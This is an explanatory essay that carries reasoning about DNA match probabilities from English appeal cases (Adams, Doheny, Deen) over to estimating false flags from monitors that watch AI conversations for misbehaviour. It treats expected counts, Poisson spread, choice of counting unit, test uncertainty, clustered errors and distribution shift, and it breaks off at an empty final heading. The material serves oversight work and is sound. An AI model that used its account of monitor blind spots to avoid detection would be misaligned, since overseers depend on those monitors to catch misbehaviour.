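# Match probability and the expected number of coincident matches: reporting false positives among flagged AI behaviours

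## The Adams guidance: telling jurors how many people would match

Companies that run AI systems often use a second program, a monitor, to search the systems' conversations for misbehaviour. The monitor flags conversations that look suspicious, and sometimes it flags a harmless one. Suppose it makes this mistake on only 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations, but examines 10 million conversations a month. An evaluator reporting on these flags could give the error rate, which sounds close to perfect, or could warn readers to expect about 1,000 mistaken flags a month. Which figure should the report give?

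English criminal courts had to settle much the same question about DNA in the 1990s. A forensic laboratory measures a person's DNA only at a limited number of places where people tend to differ, and the results make up a DNA profile. When the profile from a crime scene agrees with a suspect's, the laboratory reports a match, but somebody else may share that profile. Scientists therefore attach a match probability, which is the chance that a person who is not the source would match the crime sample. Statisticians also call this the "random match probability", and the Court of Appeal has called it the "random occurrence ratio". A coincident match is a match with someone who shares the profile but is not the source.

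Judges decided that jurors should hear how many people would be expected to match, not just the tiny match probability. That decision came out of appeals by two different men named Adams, whose cases are easy to mix up.

### Denis Adams and the rejection of Bayes' theorem

In January 1995 a jury convicted Denis Adams, the better-known man, of rape. His DNA matched semen from the victim, and the prosecution put the match probability at 1 in 200 million. Almost all the other evidence favoured him. The victim had described a man in his twenties, but Adams was 37, and she did not pick him out at an identity parade. A former girlfriend gave him an alibi, which the prosecution did not challenge. *Fundamentals of statistical evidence* (Aitken and Taroni, 2008), a primer for lawyers, mentions only one other link between Adams and the crime, that he lived locally.

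The defence disputed the DNA match probability of 1 in 200 million, arguing for 1 in 20 million or even 1 in 2 million. In a country of 60 million people, these three figures imply an expected 0.3, 3 and 30 coincident matches. All three probabilities sound like certainty to a layperson, but a jury might reasonably feel differently about a man whose profile matches about 30 other people than about a man whose profile probably matches no one else.

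Adams's lawyers feared that the DNA evidence would outweigh all the other evidence, so they called the statistician Peter Donnelly to teach the jury Bayes' theorem (Balding, 1997, *Probable cause?*). This is a rule for revising the odds on a claim as evidence comes in. For each item of evidence, one multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. Donnelly offered possible values for the evidence that didn't come with numbers, such as the chance that Adams would produce an alibi witness if he were guilty and if he were innocent. On those values the case against Adams was only moderately strong, but the jury convicted him.

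The Court of Appeal overturned the conviction in April 1996, in what Balding calls "a bizarre twist". The trial judge had summed up the theorem incorrectly, so the defence won its appeal because of evidence it had itself introduced. But the judges also said the jury should never have heard that evidence. Rose, Hidden and Buxton (1996), in *Regina v Adams*, held that jurors reach a verdict by applying common sense and knowledge of the world to the evidence together, and that a formula applied to each item separately is the wrong tool for that. The judges also could not see how twelve jurors could run one calculation on twelve sets of opinions. Jurors who broadly agree on how convincing a witness was may still pick different percentages, and could settle the difference only by taking an average that represents nobody's view.

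Neither side had argued the point, so the ruling did not bind the next court. At the retrial that September, the judge allowed the theorem again. This time the jurors received a form with blanks for their own probabilities, and calculators to work out the result. They convicted, and Adams appealed a second time. LCCSA's *R v Denis Adams (No.2)* (1997), a case note from the association of London's criminal solicitors, dates the decision to 16 October 1997 and names Lord Bingham, the Lord Chief Justice, as the presiding judge. His court dismissed the appeal and condemned the method more firmly than before, as "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment".

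Statisticians objected to the Adams ruling. Aitken and Taroni write of the court's "reflex defensiveness", and Balding pointed out that few opponents of using Bayes' theorem in court can offer jurors a better way to avoid the pitfalls. However, the ruling is narrower than its tone suggests. Lord Bingham's court barred experts from getting jurors to put numbers on non-scientific evidence, such as an alibi or a failed identification, but still allowed a number for the DNA evidence. Jurors would go on hearing one extremely precise figure alongside a good deal of evidence with no figures, and somebody had to decide how to express that figure.

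### "Four or five" men

The guidance on counting people comes from a judgment by another panel of the same court, Lord Justice Phillips and two colleagues. They gave it on 31 July 1996, between Denis Adams's two appeals, and it concerned two other men's convictions. LCCSA's *R v Alan James Doheny : R v Gary Andrew Adams* (1996) gives the men's full names, which show that the Adams in this case is Gary, not Denis.

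*Regina v Doheny, Adams* (Phillips, Jowitt and Keene, 1996) contains a model direction for trial judges that gives jurors the approximate number of men who would match, instead of the match probability. The judge tells the jurors that, if they accept the scientific evidence, there are probably only "about four or five males" who could have left the stain, and that the defendant is one of them. The jurors must then decide, on all the evidence, whether they are sure that he left it or whether one of the others may have.

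The judges also explained how they expected the other evidence to do this. In their example, 26 men in the United Kingdom have the matching profile. If the suspect has a convincing alibi at the other end of England, it is highly improbable that he did it, despite the match. If he was near the scene, it would be an almost incredible coincidence for another of the 26 to have been in the same neighbourhood at the time, so a fairly slight connection with the crime may be enough to convict. The defendant starts out as one of 26, and the other evidence makes his guilt more or less likely, so a juror who hears "26 men" would be wrong to conclude that he is no more likely to be guilty than any of the other 25. Donnelly had tried to teach the same reasoning, but the judges' version counts people instead of using odds and leaves out the arithmetic.

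A second version of the direction is widely quoted. It assumes a match probability of 1 in 20 million and a British population of about 60 million. It puts the number of people who will match, besides the accused, at about two or three on average and "certainly no more than 6 or 7". The juror has to decide whether the culprit is the accused or one of these others, who probably live all over the country. Some of them will be the wrong sex or age. The Open University's free online course *Digital forensics* states that the Court of Appeal said the jury should have heard these words.

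The court almost certainly did not say the 1-in-20-million passage. The direction in *Doheny* is worded differently, and nothing like the passage appears in the extracts that Aitken and Taroni print from the two Denis Adams judgments. The words come from Donnelly (2005), an article in the magazine *Significance* about his time as the defence's expert, and are probably his paraphrase of the guidance for readers interested in statistics.

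The paraphrase is good, but it differs from the original in whom it counts. Phillips's "four or five" includes the defendant, while Donnelly's "two or three" covers only the coincident matches. An evaluator who wants to know how many behaviours a monitor has flagged by mistake needs a count like Donnelly's.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

The judges in *Doheny* were trying to prevent a mistake that had already caused at least one conviction to be overturned. *Assessing the Probative Value of DNA Evidence*, a guide by Puch-Solis, Roberts and colleagues for the Royal Statistical Society from the early 2010s, reproduces the questioning in the trial of Andrew Deen, where the match probability was 1 in 3 million. Prosecuting counsel asked the expert whether "the likelihood of this being any other man but Andrew Deen" was one in 3 million, and the expert agreed. Asked for his conclusion, he said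 that the semen came from Deen and, when pressed, that he was sure of it.

The expert gave a match probability of 1 in 3 million, which is the probability that Deen would match if he did not leave the stain. The expert then accepted that figure as the answer to a different question from counsel, which was how likely it was that Deen did not leave the stain, given that he matched. That depends on how many other people would match, and Puch-Solis and colleagues estimate that about 20 people in the United Kingdom would have shared the profile in Deen's case. The Court of Appeal under Lord Taylor overturned the conviction in *Regina v Deen* in 1993, partly because of this confusion. The expert at Alan Doheny's trial had made the same mistake. He gave a match probability of 1 in 40 million, accepted the same figure as the likelihood that the source was anybody but Doheny, and said he was sure.

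Lawyers call the error the prosecutor's fallacy, since it usually favours the prosecution, and statisticians call it transposing the conditional. Aitken and Taroni give an example, from the statistician John Darroch, in which the two questions have very different answers. A town has 20,000 men who could have committed a rape, and 200 of them are miners. Traces at the scene show that the attacker, who acted alone, was a miner, and every miner in the town carries the same traces on his clothes or in his home.

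- Of the 19,999 innocent men, 199 carry the traces. The chance of finding them on an innocent man is about 1 in 100.
- Of the 200 men who carry the traces, 199 are innocent. The chance that a man with the traces is innocent is 199 in 200.

A prosecutor who found the traces on a suspect and told the jury there was only a 1 in 100 chance that the suspect was innocent would be badly wrong.

*Doheny* addresses the fallacy in two ways. Experts must keep to the match probability and not give an opinion on how likely it is that the defendant left the stain. The judge then converts the probability into a number of people, and it is hard to mistake "four or five men, of whom he is one" for a statement that he is almost certainly guilty.

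Courts have continued to make the error. The Privy Council, which hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, applied *Doheny* in 2003 to a Jamaican case in which the trial judge had committed the fallacy. Puch-Solis and colleagues found that the Court of Appeal itself committed it in 2011, when Lord Justice Laws summarised the facts of a case about DNA on the magazine of a gun. Laws wrote that an incomplete profile matched the appellant and that the chance of its coming from someone else was one in a million. They reply that if the culprit could be any of the eight million people in greater London, eight people besides the appellant should match. On the DNA alone, the chance that it came from someone else would then be 8 in 9, or 89%.

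### How far courts follow the direction now

The direction is still official advice. *The Crown Court Compendium* (Maddison, Ormerod and colleagues, 2024), the handbook Crown Court judges use to draft their directions to juries, gives the sentence about "4 or 5 white males in the UK" as the model to follow. It also supplies a template with a blank for the number of people who could have left the DNA. The newest version of the handbook (Judicial College, 2026) includes revisions up to March of that year. Puch-Solis and colleagues wrote that no English court had ever questioned the *Doheny* ruling, but that some forensic scientists ignored it when testifying and nobody could tell how many.

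The template in the 2024 edition has a flaw that shows how slippery the subject is. Maddison and colleagues tell judges to avoid the prosecutor's fallacy, and they correctly define the random occurrence ratio as the frequency of the profile in the population. A few lines later, their model wording has the judge describe the same ratio as the probability that the DNA came from "someone other than D", the defendant. That is the fallacy. A judge who read the template aloud would commit it and then, in the next paragraph, give the jury the count that is supposed to prevent it. (The Lady Chief Justice does warn, in the foreword, against following the handbook slavishly.)

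A bigger difficulty is that laboratories now report much smaller match probabilities. The template's "four or five men" suited the profiles of the mid-1990s. In *Lashley*, an appeal in 2000 over DNA on a cigarette, the figure was still between seven and ten males in the United Kingdom. For a full profile from one person, scientists now report a match probability of 1 in a billion, which gives an expected 0.06 coincident matches in a country of 60 million. A judge cannot sensibly put that number into the template. If a judge rounded it to zero and told the jury that only one person could have left the stain, the judge would be giving the opinion that *Doheny* forbids experts to give.

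In *An expert’s Top 5 Tips for Counsel dealing with DNA evidence?*, the forensic scientist Sue Carney advises barristers against using the 1 in a billion figure to work out how many people in a population would match. She says the figure is a ceiling on how strong a claim scientists are willing to make, and that a full match is really many orders of magnitude rarer. Puch-Solis and colleagues had used the figure this way to estimate that perhaps seven other people in the world would match. If Carney is right about where the billion comes from, seven is at best an upper limit.

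Recent appeals have therefore been about other questions. In the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Tsekiri* (2017), the only evidence against a man convicted of robbery was DNA on the door handle of the victim's car, with a match probability of 1 in a billion. The judges held that such a match can be enough on its own for a case to go to the jury. The questions they listed for trial judges are mostly about how the DNA got there: whether the defendant has an innocent explanation, how easily somebody could have moved the object, and whether another person could have carried the defendant's DNA to it. Puch-Solis and colleagues point out that a single match probability does not apply to mixed samples. In a 2013 judgment published by The National Archives, the court rejected defendants' argument, based on *Doheny*, that an expert could not assess such DNA for the jury without a statistic.

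So the guidance stands, but it suits fewer DNA cases than it did in 1996. It works where the match probability is small but the population is large enough to contain several coincident matches. DNA cases were normally like that then, and a monitor that examines 10 million conversations a month is in the same situation now.

### From matches to flags

A monitor flags a conversation or action when it marks it as possible misbehaviour. A false flag is a flag on harmless behaviour. The false-flag rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, which is 1 in 10,000 in the invented deployment. A true case is an item in which the misbehaviour occurred, whether or not the monitor flagged it. Most of the legal terms have a counterpart in AI monitoring.

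| DNA evidence | Monitoring an AI system |
|---|---|
| A person whose profile the laboratory could compare | A conversation that the monitor examines |
| Match | Flag |
| Coincident match | False flag |
| Match probability | False-flag rate |
| Population: everyone who could have left the stain | Population: all the conversations examined |
| Expected count of coincident matches | Expected count of false flags |
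| The source of the stain: exactly one person | True cases: an unknown number, possibly none |

The prosecutor's fallacy applies equally to flagged conversations. A false-flag rate of 1 in 10,000 is the chance that a harmless conversation will be flagged, not the chance that a flagged conversation is harmless. An evaluator who writes "the monitor is wrong only once in 10,000 times" above a list of flags invites readers to confuse the two, as the expert did in Deen's trial.

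The last row of the table shows how the two settings differ. In a case like Denis Adams's, the jury knew that one man had left the stain, so it could estimate the size of the group it was choosing from once it had a rough number of coincident matches. An evaluator who expects 1,000 false flags can't do the same, because the month's conversations may contain thousands of true cases or none.

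## How the expected count is calculated and what can distort it

The figure of 1,000 false flags a month comes from one multiplication. If N is the number of comparisons and p is the chance of error in each, the expected count is N × p. For the invented deployment, that is:

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 false flags a month

The expected number of false flags is the number of harmless conversations multiplied by 1/10,000, the chance that the monitor flags any one of them. To see why, suppose each harmless conversation scores 1 if the monitor flags it and 0 if it doesn't. Each conversation's expected score is then 1/10,000. The number of false flags is the sum of the scores, and the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values, even if the monitor's mistakes tend to occur together.

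Strictly, N should exclude true cases, because flagging one isn't a false positive. Nobody knows how many true cases there are, but including them makes almost no difference while misbehaviour is rare. If 10,000 of the 10 million conversations were true cases, excluding them would lower the expected count from 1,000 to 999.

Lawyers use the same calculation. Before O. J. Simpson's murder trial, a police blood expert testified that about 0.43% of people had the blood characteristics found in a trail of drops leading away from the scene. On cross-examination he agreed that this meant about 40,000 people in Los Angeles County, as Koehler reports in *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence* (1996). The percentage had helped the prosecution, but restating the same blood test result as a number of people helped the defence.

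### How much the actual number varies

An average of 3 coincident matches doesn't mean that there will be exactly 3. If matches are independent of one another and each is very unlikely, their number follows the Poisson distribution, a formula that needs only the average. With m for the expected count, the chance of exactly k matches is

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1 (0! counts as 1).

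We can use the formula to check Donnelly's paraphrase of the court's guidance, in which the expected count is 3 and the number of other matching people is "certainly no more than 6 or 7".

| Coincident matches | Chance, if the expected count is 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 14.9% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 3 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 16.8% |
| 5 | 10.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% |
| 7 | 2.2% |
| 8 or more | 1.2% |

"Certainly" is too strong, because more than 7 matches will occur about 1.2% of the time, and more than 6 about 3.4% of the time. The error probably does little harm, since a juror would reason about eight other people in much the same way as about seven. The top row of the table shows a 5% chance that nobody else in the country matches, even though the jury has just heard that two or three other people will match on average.

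Large counts vary less relative to their average. The standard deviation of a Poisson count, which measures its typical distance from the average, is the square root of the average. For an average of 3 matches that is 1.7, more than half the average, but for an average of 1,000 false flags a month it is 32, or about 3%. In about 95% of months the number of false flags should fall between 940 and 1,060. If an evaluator learned that a month had produced 1,200, they could rule out bad luck and should suspect that the false-flag rate has changed or that the monitor's mistakes come in groups.

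### Expected counts below one

Nobody can picture 0.06 of a person, the expected count in Britain for a match probability of 1 in a billion. When the count falls below one, it is better to give the chance that at least one other person matches. The Poisson formula makes the chance of no matches e^(−m), so the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−Np)

For an expected count of 0.06, this comes to 5.8%. When the count is small, the two numbers are nearly equal, so "0.06 expected matches" means "about a 6% chance that anybody else matches". The difference grows with the count. An expected count of 1 corresponds to a 63% chance of at least one match, and an expected count of 3 to a 95% chance.

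Koehler uses an equivalent formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, to show how easily people mistake a rare profile for a unique one. With 5.5 billion other people on Earth, as there were in the mid-1990s, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one of them has a profile shared by one person in a billion. Even for a profile shared by one person in a trillion, the chance is about 1 in 182.

The formula also applies to small AI deployments. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, for 500 tasks a month, and its monitor wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless tasks. The expected count is 0.05 false flags a month, so the chance of at least one in a given month is about 5%. Over a year the expected count is 0.6 and the chance of at least one false flag is 45%, which may surprise a manager who was told only the "1 in 10,000" rate.

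Modern DNA profiles give an expected count much lower than 0.06. According to *Making Sense of Forensic Genetics* (2017), a guide from the British charity Sense about Science, European police laboratories typically measure DNA at 16 or more loci, the places where people tend to differ. The probability that two full profiles match by chance is around 1 in 100 million billion. The chance that any unrelated person in the country shares a full profile is therefore below one in a billion, so coincidence is no longer the main concern.

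### Errors that the match probability leaves out

In October 2011 police arrested Adam Scott, a teenager from Plymouth, for a rape in Manchester, more than 200 miles away. A forensic scientist put the chance of the match at about 1 in a billion if the DNA came from someone unrelated to him. Scott spent five months in custody. An investigation then found that the laboratory had handled his saliva, from an unconnected spitting incident, the day before it handled the rape samples, and had reused the same disposable plastic plate. As Sense about Science make clear, the DNA was Scott's, but it had got into the rape samples in the laboratory.

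A match probability covers only coincidence. In his course notes *Evaluating DNA evidence*, Balding (2016) argues that the chance of a match through error has to be added to it, and that if error is much more likely than coincidence, the match probability is effectively irrelevant. Koehler thought error was more likely than coincidence in most cases, because coincidence is so unlikely. If mishandling produced a false match in 1 of every 100,000 comparisons with an innocent suspect (an invented figure), it would make no practical difference whether the match probability was 1 in a billion or 1 in a trillion.

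Nobody knows the real laboratory error rate. Thompson (2012), in *Forensic DNA Evidence*, collects dozens of laboratory mistakes, including switched samples and misread mixtures. But the only measured error rates he knew of came from proficiency tests in the late 1980s, and he thought they had little relevance to current practice. One also cannot multiply a laboratory error rate by 60 million, because only people whose samples were in the laboratory, as Scott's was, were at risk.

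Scientists calculate a match probability from a model of how genes vary, but evaluators can measure a monitor's false-flag rate by running the monitor on harmless conversations and counting its mistakes. That count includes mistakes from every cause, as long as the test uses the same software as the deployment. If the live system sometimes attaches a flag to the wrong conversation and the test system doesn't, the measured rate will omit those errors, just as a match probability omits lab errors such as a reused plate.

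### The population is a choice

The guidance counts people across Britain, but the same match probability gives very different expected counts in other populations.

| Population | Number of people | Expected count at 1 in 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on Earth | 8 billion | 400 |
| Everyone in Britain | 60 million | 3 |
| Males in Britain | 30 million | 1.5 |
| Men in one locality | 200,000 | 0.01 |

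The last row comes close to what the defence told the jury in Denis Adams's case. Aitken and Taroni report that the jurors were to start from odds of 200,000 to 1 against guilt, before considering any evidence. Those odds would apply if about 200,000 other men were each as likely as Adams to be the attacker. A lawyer could honestly offer either an expected count of 3, which sounds like reasonable doubt, or one of 0.01, which sounds like proof.

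Neither population is wrong. Balding allows the population to include everyone on Earth, because each person is weighted by how plausible a culprit he is on the other evidence. For a crime in Marrakesh, a resident of Pyongyang has a weight of almost zero, so including him hardly matters. Someone who counts 60 million people must then use the other evidence to discount most of the matches, as the judges in *Doheny* did with their 26 men. Counting only 200,000 local men does part of that discounting in advance, by assuming that the attacker was local. A prosecutor who restricts the population in this way can't also use Adams's living locally as evidence against him, because that would count the same evidence twice.

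The choice of population can change the match probability p as well as N. Aitken and Taroni describe the murder of an English tourist in Hamilton, New Zealand, in 1992. A witness saw a man of Maori appearance run from the scene, and police later arrested a Maori man whom the witness identified. If the defence says the witness picked the wrong man, the murderer was still probably Maori, and the relevant population is Maori New Zealanders. If the defence says the accused ran from the scene but someone else was the murderer, nothing is known about the murderer's ethnicity, and the relevant population is the whole country. DNA profiles have different frequencies in the two populations, so p depends on which defence is offered.

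An evaluator of an AI monitor has to choose a unit to count as well as a population. In the invented deployment, suppose that the 10 million monthly conversations come from 1 million users with ten conversations each, that the AI takes 50 steps in each conversation, and that each false flag comes from a single misjudged step.

| What the evaluator counts | Number | Chance of a false flag in each | Expected count |
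|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in a month | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Users in a month | 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Agent steps in a month | 500 million | 1 in 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Conversations in a year | 120 million | 1 in 10,000 | 12,000 |

These rows all describe the same monitor. A company that wanted to make it look good could quote the rate per step, which is 500 times lower than the rate per user. The monthly count is about 1,000 whichever rate is used, so it is harder to manipulate in this way, but only if the reader knows that it covers a month. The average also hides large differences between users. Someone who has 1,000 conversations a month has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag in that time.

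Measuring a rate in one unit and multiplying it by a count in another can badly distort the expected count. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless steps, rather than 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations, the expected count is 50,000 false flags a month. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mistake by defining a false alarm over the whole output. Its monitor scores a conversation or a solution as the AI produces it and raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold. One low score makes a harmless conversation a false alarm, so longer conversations have more chances to be wrongly flagged.

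Their experiments on mathematical problems and harmful conversations used limits on the false alarm rate from 5% to 50%. Those limits are reasonable for comparing methods, but a 5% false alarm rate would produce 500,000 false flags a month in the invented deployment.

The best unit to count is usually the one somebody will act on. If staff read flagged conversations, the company should count conversations, and if it suspends accounts, it should count users.

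### Counting comparisons: the Easton case

In 1999 police charged Raymond Easton, a 49-year-old with Parkinson's disease, with a burglary 175 miles from his home. According to Bordell's *DNA evidence doesn’t give a ‘yes/no answer’*, he couldn't walk more than a few metres without help, and further tests eventually cleared him. Howard's *UK DNA Mismatch*, a news report from early 2000, doesn't name the suspect but almost certainly describes the same case. A computer compared DNA from the burglary with the profiles of all 666,000 people in the national DNA database and found one that matched at six loci. British authorities put the chance of such a match at 1 in 37 million. The suspect had an alibi, so police asked for a retest at ten loci, which exposed the mistake.

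The mismatch that an FBI spokesman called "mind-blowing" should not have been surprising, because the computer made 666,000 comparisons. At a match probability of 1 in 37 million per comparison, the expected count was 666,000 ÷ 37 million, or 0.018 coincident matches for each crime sample. After 56 such searches, one would expect a coincident match. The expected count grows with both the size of the database, which the authorities blamed, and the number of crime samples, because the number of comparisons is one multiplied by the other. By March 2016, according to Balding, the database held over 5 million people and half a million profiles from unsolved crimes, enough for 2.5 trillion comparisons. At 1 in 37 million, those would yield about 68,000 coincident matches. Laboratories had to measure more loci to offset the growth in comparisons.

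Searching a database also makes some laboratory errors more likely to produce a false match. If an analyst misreads a crime sample, the resulting profile probably won't match the one suspect in the case, but Thompson points out that a search compares it with everyone in the database. He describes a rape case in Sacramento in which an analyst mistook a mixture of two men's DNA for a mixture of a man's and a woman's. The search matched the resulting profile to a local man, and a supervisor discovered the misreading only after the police investigation had apparently raised doubts about the man's guilt.

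Balding concludes that finding a match by searching a database makes the DNA evidence against that person a little stronger, although many scientists have thought it makes the evidence weaker. A police force that wants to know how often its database will point to innocent people should count the comparisons it makes. A jury deciding whether Easton was the burglar needs to know how many other people in the country would be expected to match. With 60 million people and a match probability of 1 in 37 million, that is about 1.6. The search reduces this number very slightly because it rules out everyone else in the database. Balding adds that the whole case is often weaker, because there may be no other evidence against a person found this way.

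An evaluator is in the position of the police force rather than the jury, because the monitor examines everything and the evaluator wants to know how many false positives to expect.

The number of comparisons grows even faster when a laboratory compares every profile in a database with every other. The defence lawyer Bicka Barlow subpoenaed such a search of Arizona's database to challenge prosecutors' claims that the odds of a coincidental match were as remote as 1 in a trillion. The search found 122 pairs of people who matched at 9 of 13 loci, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. The database had 65,493 profiles, which form 2,144,633,778 pairs, according to course slides from the University of Washington. There are 715 ways to choose 9 loci out of 13, so there were about 1.5 trillion opportunities for a coincidental match. The statistician James Curran, quoted in the slides,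 argued that genetic theory predicts such matches and that they strengthen the models behind DNA identification.

The same thing can happen in monitoring. Suppose the invented deployment has 20 separate checks, such as for deception or leaked passwords, and each wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 10,000. The monitor then makes 200 million comparisons a month and produces 20,000 false flags. If the company also looks for coordinated misuse by comparing every conversation with every other, it must check 50 trillion pairs. Even with an error rate of 1 in a billion, it would wrongly flag 50,000 pairs.

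### Uncertainty about the rate

We have so far assumed a rate of 1 in 10,000. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate it by running the monitor on conversations that people have checked and found harmless. If the monitor flags two out of 20,000 such conversations, the best estimate is 1 in 10,000. But an estimate based on only two flags is imprecise, and another 20,000 conversations might have produced none or five.

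The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. Its lower end is the rate at which two or more false flags would occur in only 2.5% of such tests, and its upper end is the rate at which two or fewer would occur in only 2.5%. For two false flags, the Poisson formula gives limits of 0.24 and 7.2 per 20,000 conversations. The deployment has 500 times as many conversations, so the interval for the expected count runs from about 120 to 3,600 a month, far wider than the range of 940 to 1,060 that chance would produce if the rate were known exactly.

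A monitor that raises no false flags in a test can still raise them in use. If its true false-positive rate is p, the chance of no false flags in n harmless conversations is about e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is 3, so after a test with no false flags, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For a test of 20,000 conversations, the limit is 3 in 20,000, or 1,500 false flags a month at 10 million harmless conversations a month. A monitor with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 13.5% chance of raising no false flags in that test, so a developer who tests several such monitors may well find one that raises none.

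| False flags in the test | Harmless test conversations | Best estimate for a month | 95% limits for the expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 0 | Up to 1,500 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 120 to 3,600 |
| 20 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 610 to 1,540 |
| 200 | 2 million | 1,000 | 870 to 1,150 |

Some methods build this caution into the monitor. In one that Schirmer and colleagues use, the developer chooses the threshold as if the monitor had raised one more false alarm than it did. The number of false alarms plus one, divided by the number of harmless test examples plus one, must not exceed the target rate. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the developer needs at least 9,999 harmless examples, and with that minimum, none may set off a false alarm. Even then, the method guarantees only that the average false-alarm rate, over all the test sets the developer might have drawn, will meet the target.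 The paper also covers a stricter method, which guarantees that the rate will meet the target for all but a small share of those test sets. By the rule of three, 95% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless examples without a false alarm.

For DNA, uncertainty about the match probability also raises the expected count, an effect that people tend to miss. Balding shows that this happens even though the true probability could be either higher or lower than the estimate. In his example, a crime takes place on an island with 100 possible culprits besides the suspect. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of sharing the suspect's rare trait, so the expected count is 1. If the 1 in 100 is uncertain, with a standard deviation of half its size, the expected count rises to 1.25, because finding the trait in the suspect is a sign that it may be more common than previously thought.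 The calculation replaces the estimated match probability p with p + σ²/p, where σ is the standard deviation. Balding adds that for real DNA profiles the second term is often much larger than the first, which would more than double the count.

The adjustment doesn't apply to a forecast of false flags made before the month begins, because the evaluator has not yet seen any. For that forecast, the expected count is N times the average of the possible rates. Once reviewers start finding harmless conversations among those flagged, they are learning about the rate in the way Balding describes, and the evaluator should revise the forecast.

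### Mistakes that are not independent

Denis Adams had a half-brother in his twenties, the age the victim had given for her attacker. Nobody tested the half-brother's DNA. Because relatives share DNA, he was much more likely to match than a stranger, and the prosecution's figure of 1 in 200 million did not account for this.

When people have different chances of matching, the expected count is the sum of those chances. Balding uses an example to show how much one relative can matter. Besides the defendant, the possible culprits are his brother, who has a 1 in 100 chance of matching, and 100 unrelated men, who each have a chance of 1 in a million. The unrelated men add 0.0001 to the expected count and the brother adds 0.01, so the brother accounts for 99% of it. Experts sometimes leave relatives out of the calculation. In a burglary appeal published by BAILII, an archive of judgments, the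 Crown's expert gave a probability of 1 in 86 million on the assumption that the appellant had no close relatives.

Relatives change the expected count. In other cases the average stays the same but false matches occur in clusters, which makes the count much less predictable. In what Thompson calls perhaps the most telling contamination incident, German police hunted a woman whose DNA had turned up at dozens of crime scenes, on guns, cigarette packs and biscuits. She worked for a manufacturer of the cotton swabs that crime laboratories use to collect DNA and had accidentally contaminated them, so a single mistake produced dozens of false matches.

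AI monitoring is prone to the same problem. The conversations in a deployment usually come from copies of one model, and many begin with the same instructions, as when thousands of people use the same chemistry tutor. Copies that receive similar prompts tend to give similar answers. If a monitor wrongly flags one of the tutor's harmless explanations as a recipe for explosives, it is likely to flag similar explanations in other conversations too.

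Suppose false flags in the invented deployment arrive in groups of 100. The expected count is still 1,000 a month, now made up of 10 groups on average. The number of groups has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.2, so the number of false flags has a standard deviation of about 316 instead of 32. In general, groups of size g multiply the standard deviation by √g. Most months would now have between 400 and 1,700 false flags, so a month with 1,200 would be unremarkable. With groups of 1,000, 37% of months would have no false flags and 26% would have at least 2,000, so the average, though correct, would be of little help in deciding how many reviewers to hire.

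Grouping also weakens the test. Suppose the 20,000 harmless test conversations come from 200 different prompts, with 100 conversations each, and the monitor always gives the same verdict on conversations from the same prompt. The evaluator has then run only 200 independent tests. If none produces a false flag, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 200 on the false-flag rate, or 150,000 false flags a month instead of 1,500. Real monitors will fall somewhere between these extremes, but readers cannot tell where if a report gives the number of test conversations without the number of different prompts.

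### Test conversations and real traffic

All of these calculations assume that the test conversations resemble those in the deployment. Schirmer and colleagues state that their guarantees hold if the test examples come from the same distribution as the deployment data. Even then, a monitor can exceed its limit on false alarms. One of the four they compared did so at limits of 5% and 10%, on solutions to mathematical problems written by the weaker of two models.

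The assumption can easily fail, because a small part of the traffic can produce most of the mistakes. Suppose the test set contains only everyday conversations, on which the monitor's true false-flag rate is 1 in 10,000. In deployment, 1% of conversations are with security researchers, who discuss hacking for legitimate reasons, and the monitor wrongly flags 1 in 100 of these. Each month, everyday conversations produce 990 false flags and the researchers' conversations produce another 1,000, so the expected count is almost double what the test implied. A larger test set of the same kind would have made the evaluator more confident in the test's estimate without correcting it.

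Forensic scientists have a similar difficulty. Balding notes that they estimate how rare a profile is partly from samples that happened to be available, not random ones, and never know exactly which group's frequencies apply to a case. An evaluator can do better by having people check a random sample of the month's real conversations. But if the monitor wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations, the checkers would have to read 100,000 of them to find about ten false flags, and start again whenever the model, the monitor or the users changed.

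## From the expected count to the chance that one flag is false

A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation wants to know how likely it is that the flag is false. The reviewer can't work that out from an expected count of 1,000 false flags a month alone. For DNA matches, statisticians relate the expected count to this probability with a puzzle called the island problem. Someone has committed a murder on an isolated island. The police arrest an islander at random, find that he matches a trace left by the murderer, and have no other evidence. How likely is it that he is the source of the trace?

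Let N be the number of other islanders and p the match probability. The murderer certainly matches, and so, on average, do Np innocent people. The suspect belongs to this group of 1 + Np people, and nothing distinguishes him from the rest of it, so the chance that he is the source is

1 / (1 + Np)

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. Before the test, the odds on his guilt are 1 to N. A match is 1/p times as probable if he is the source as if he isn't, which changes the odds to 1 to Np.

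Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and Evidence*, consider an example with 100 other islanders and a match probability of 0.004. The expected number of coincident matches is 0.4, so the chance that the suspect is the source is 71%, whereas the prosecutor's fallacy would give 99.6%. In a country of 60 million with a match probability of 1 in 20 million, three other people are expected to match, so the chance is 25%.

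They also describe a plausible shortcut that gives the wrong answer. The suspect's chance of guilt is 100% if nobody else matches, one half if one other person does, and one third if two others do. The shortcut averages these chances over the possible numbers of other matches, which gives 82% instead of 71%, or 32% instead of 25% when three other matches are expected. It ignores that the police arrested him at random. A random arrest is more likely to find a match on an island where many people match, so his match is evidence that many do. The higher figure would be right if the police had tested islanders one after another until somebody matched, and had not revealed how many they tested.

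### The figures given to the Adams jury

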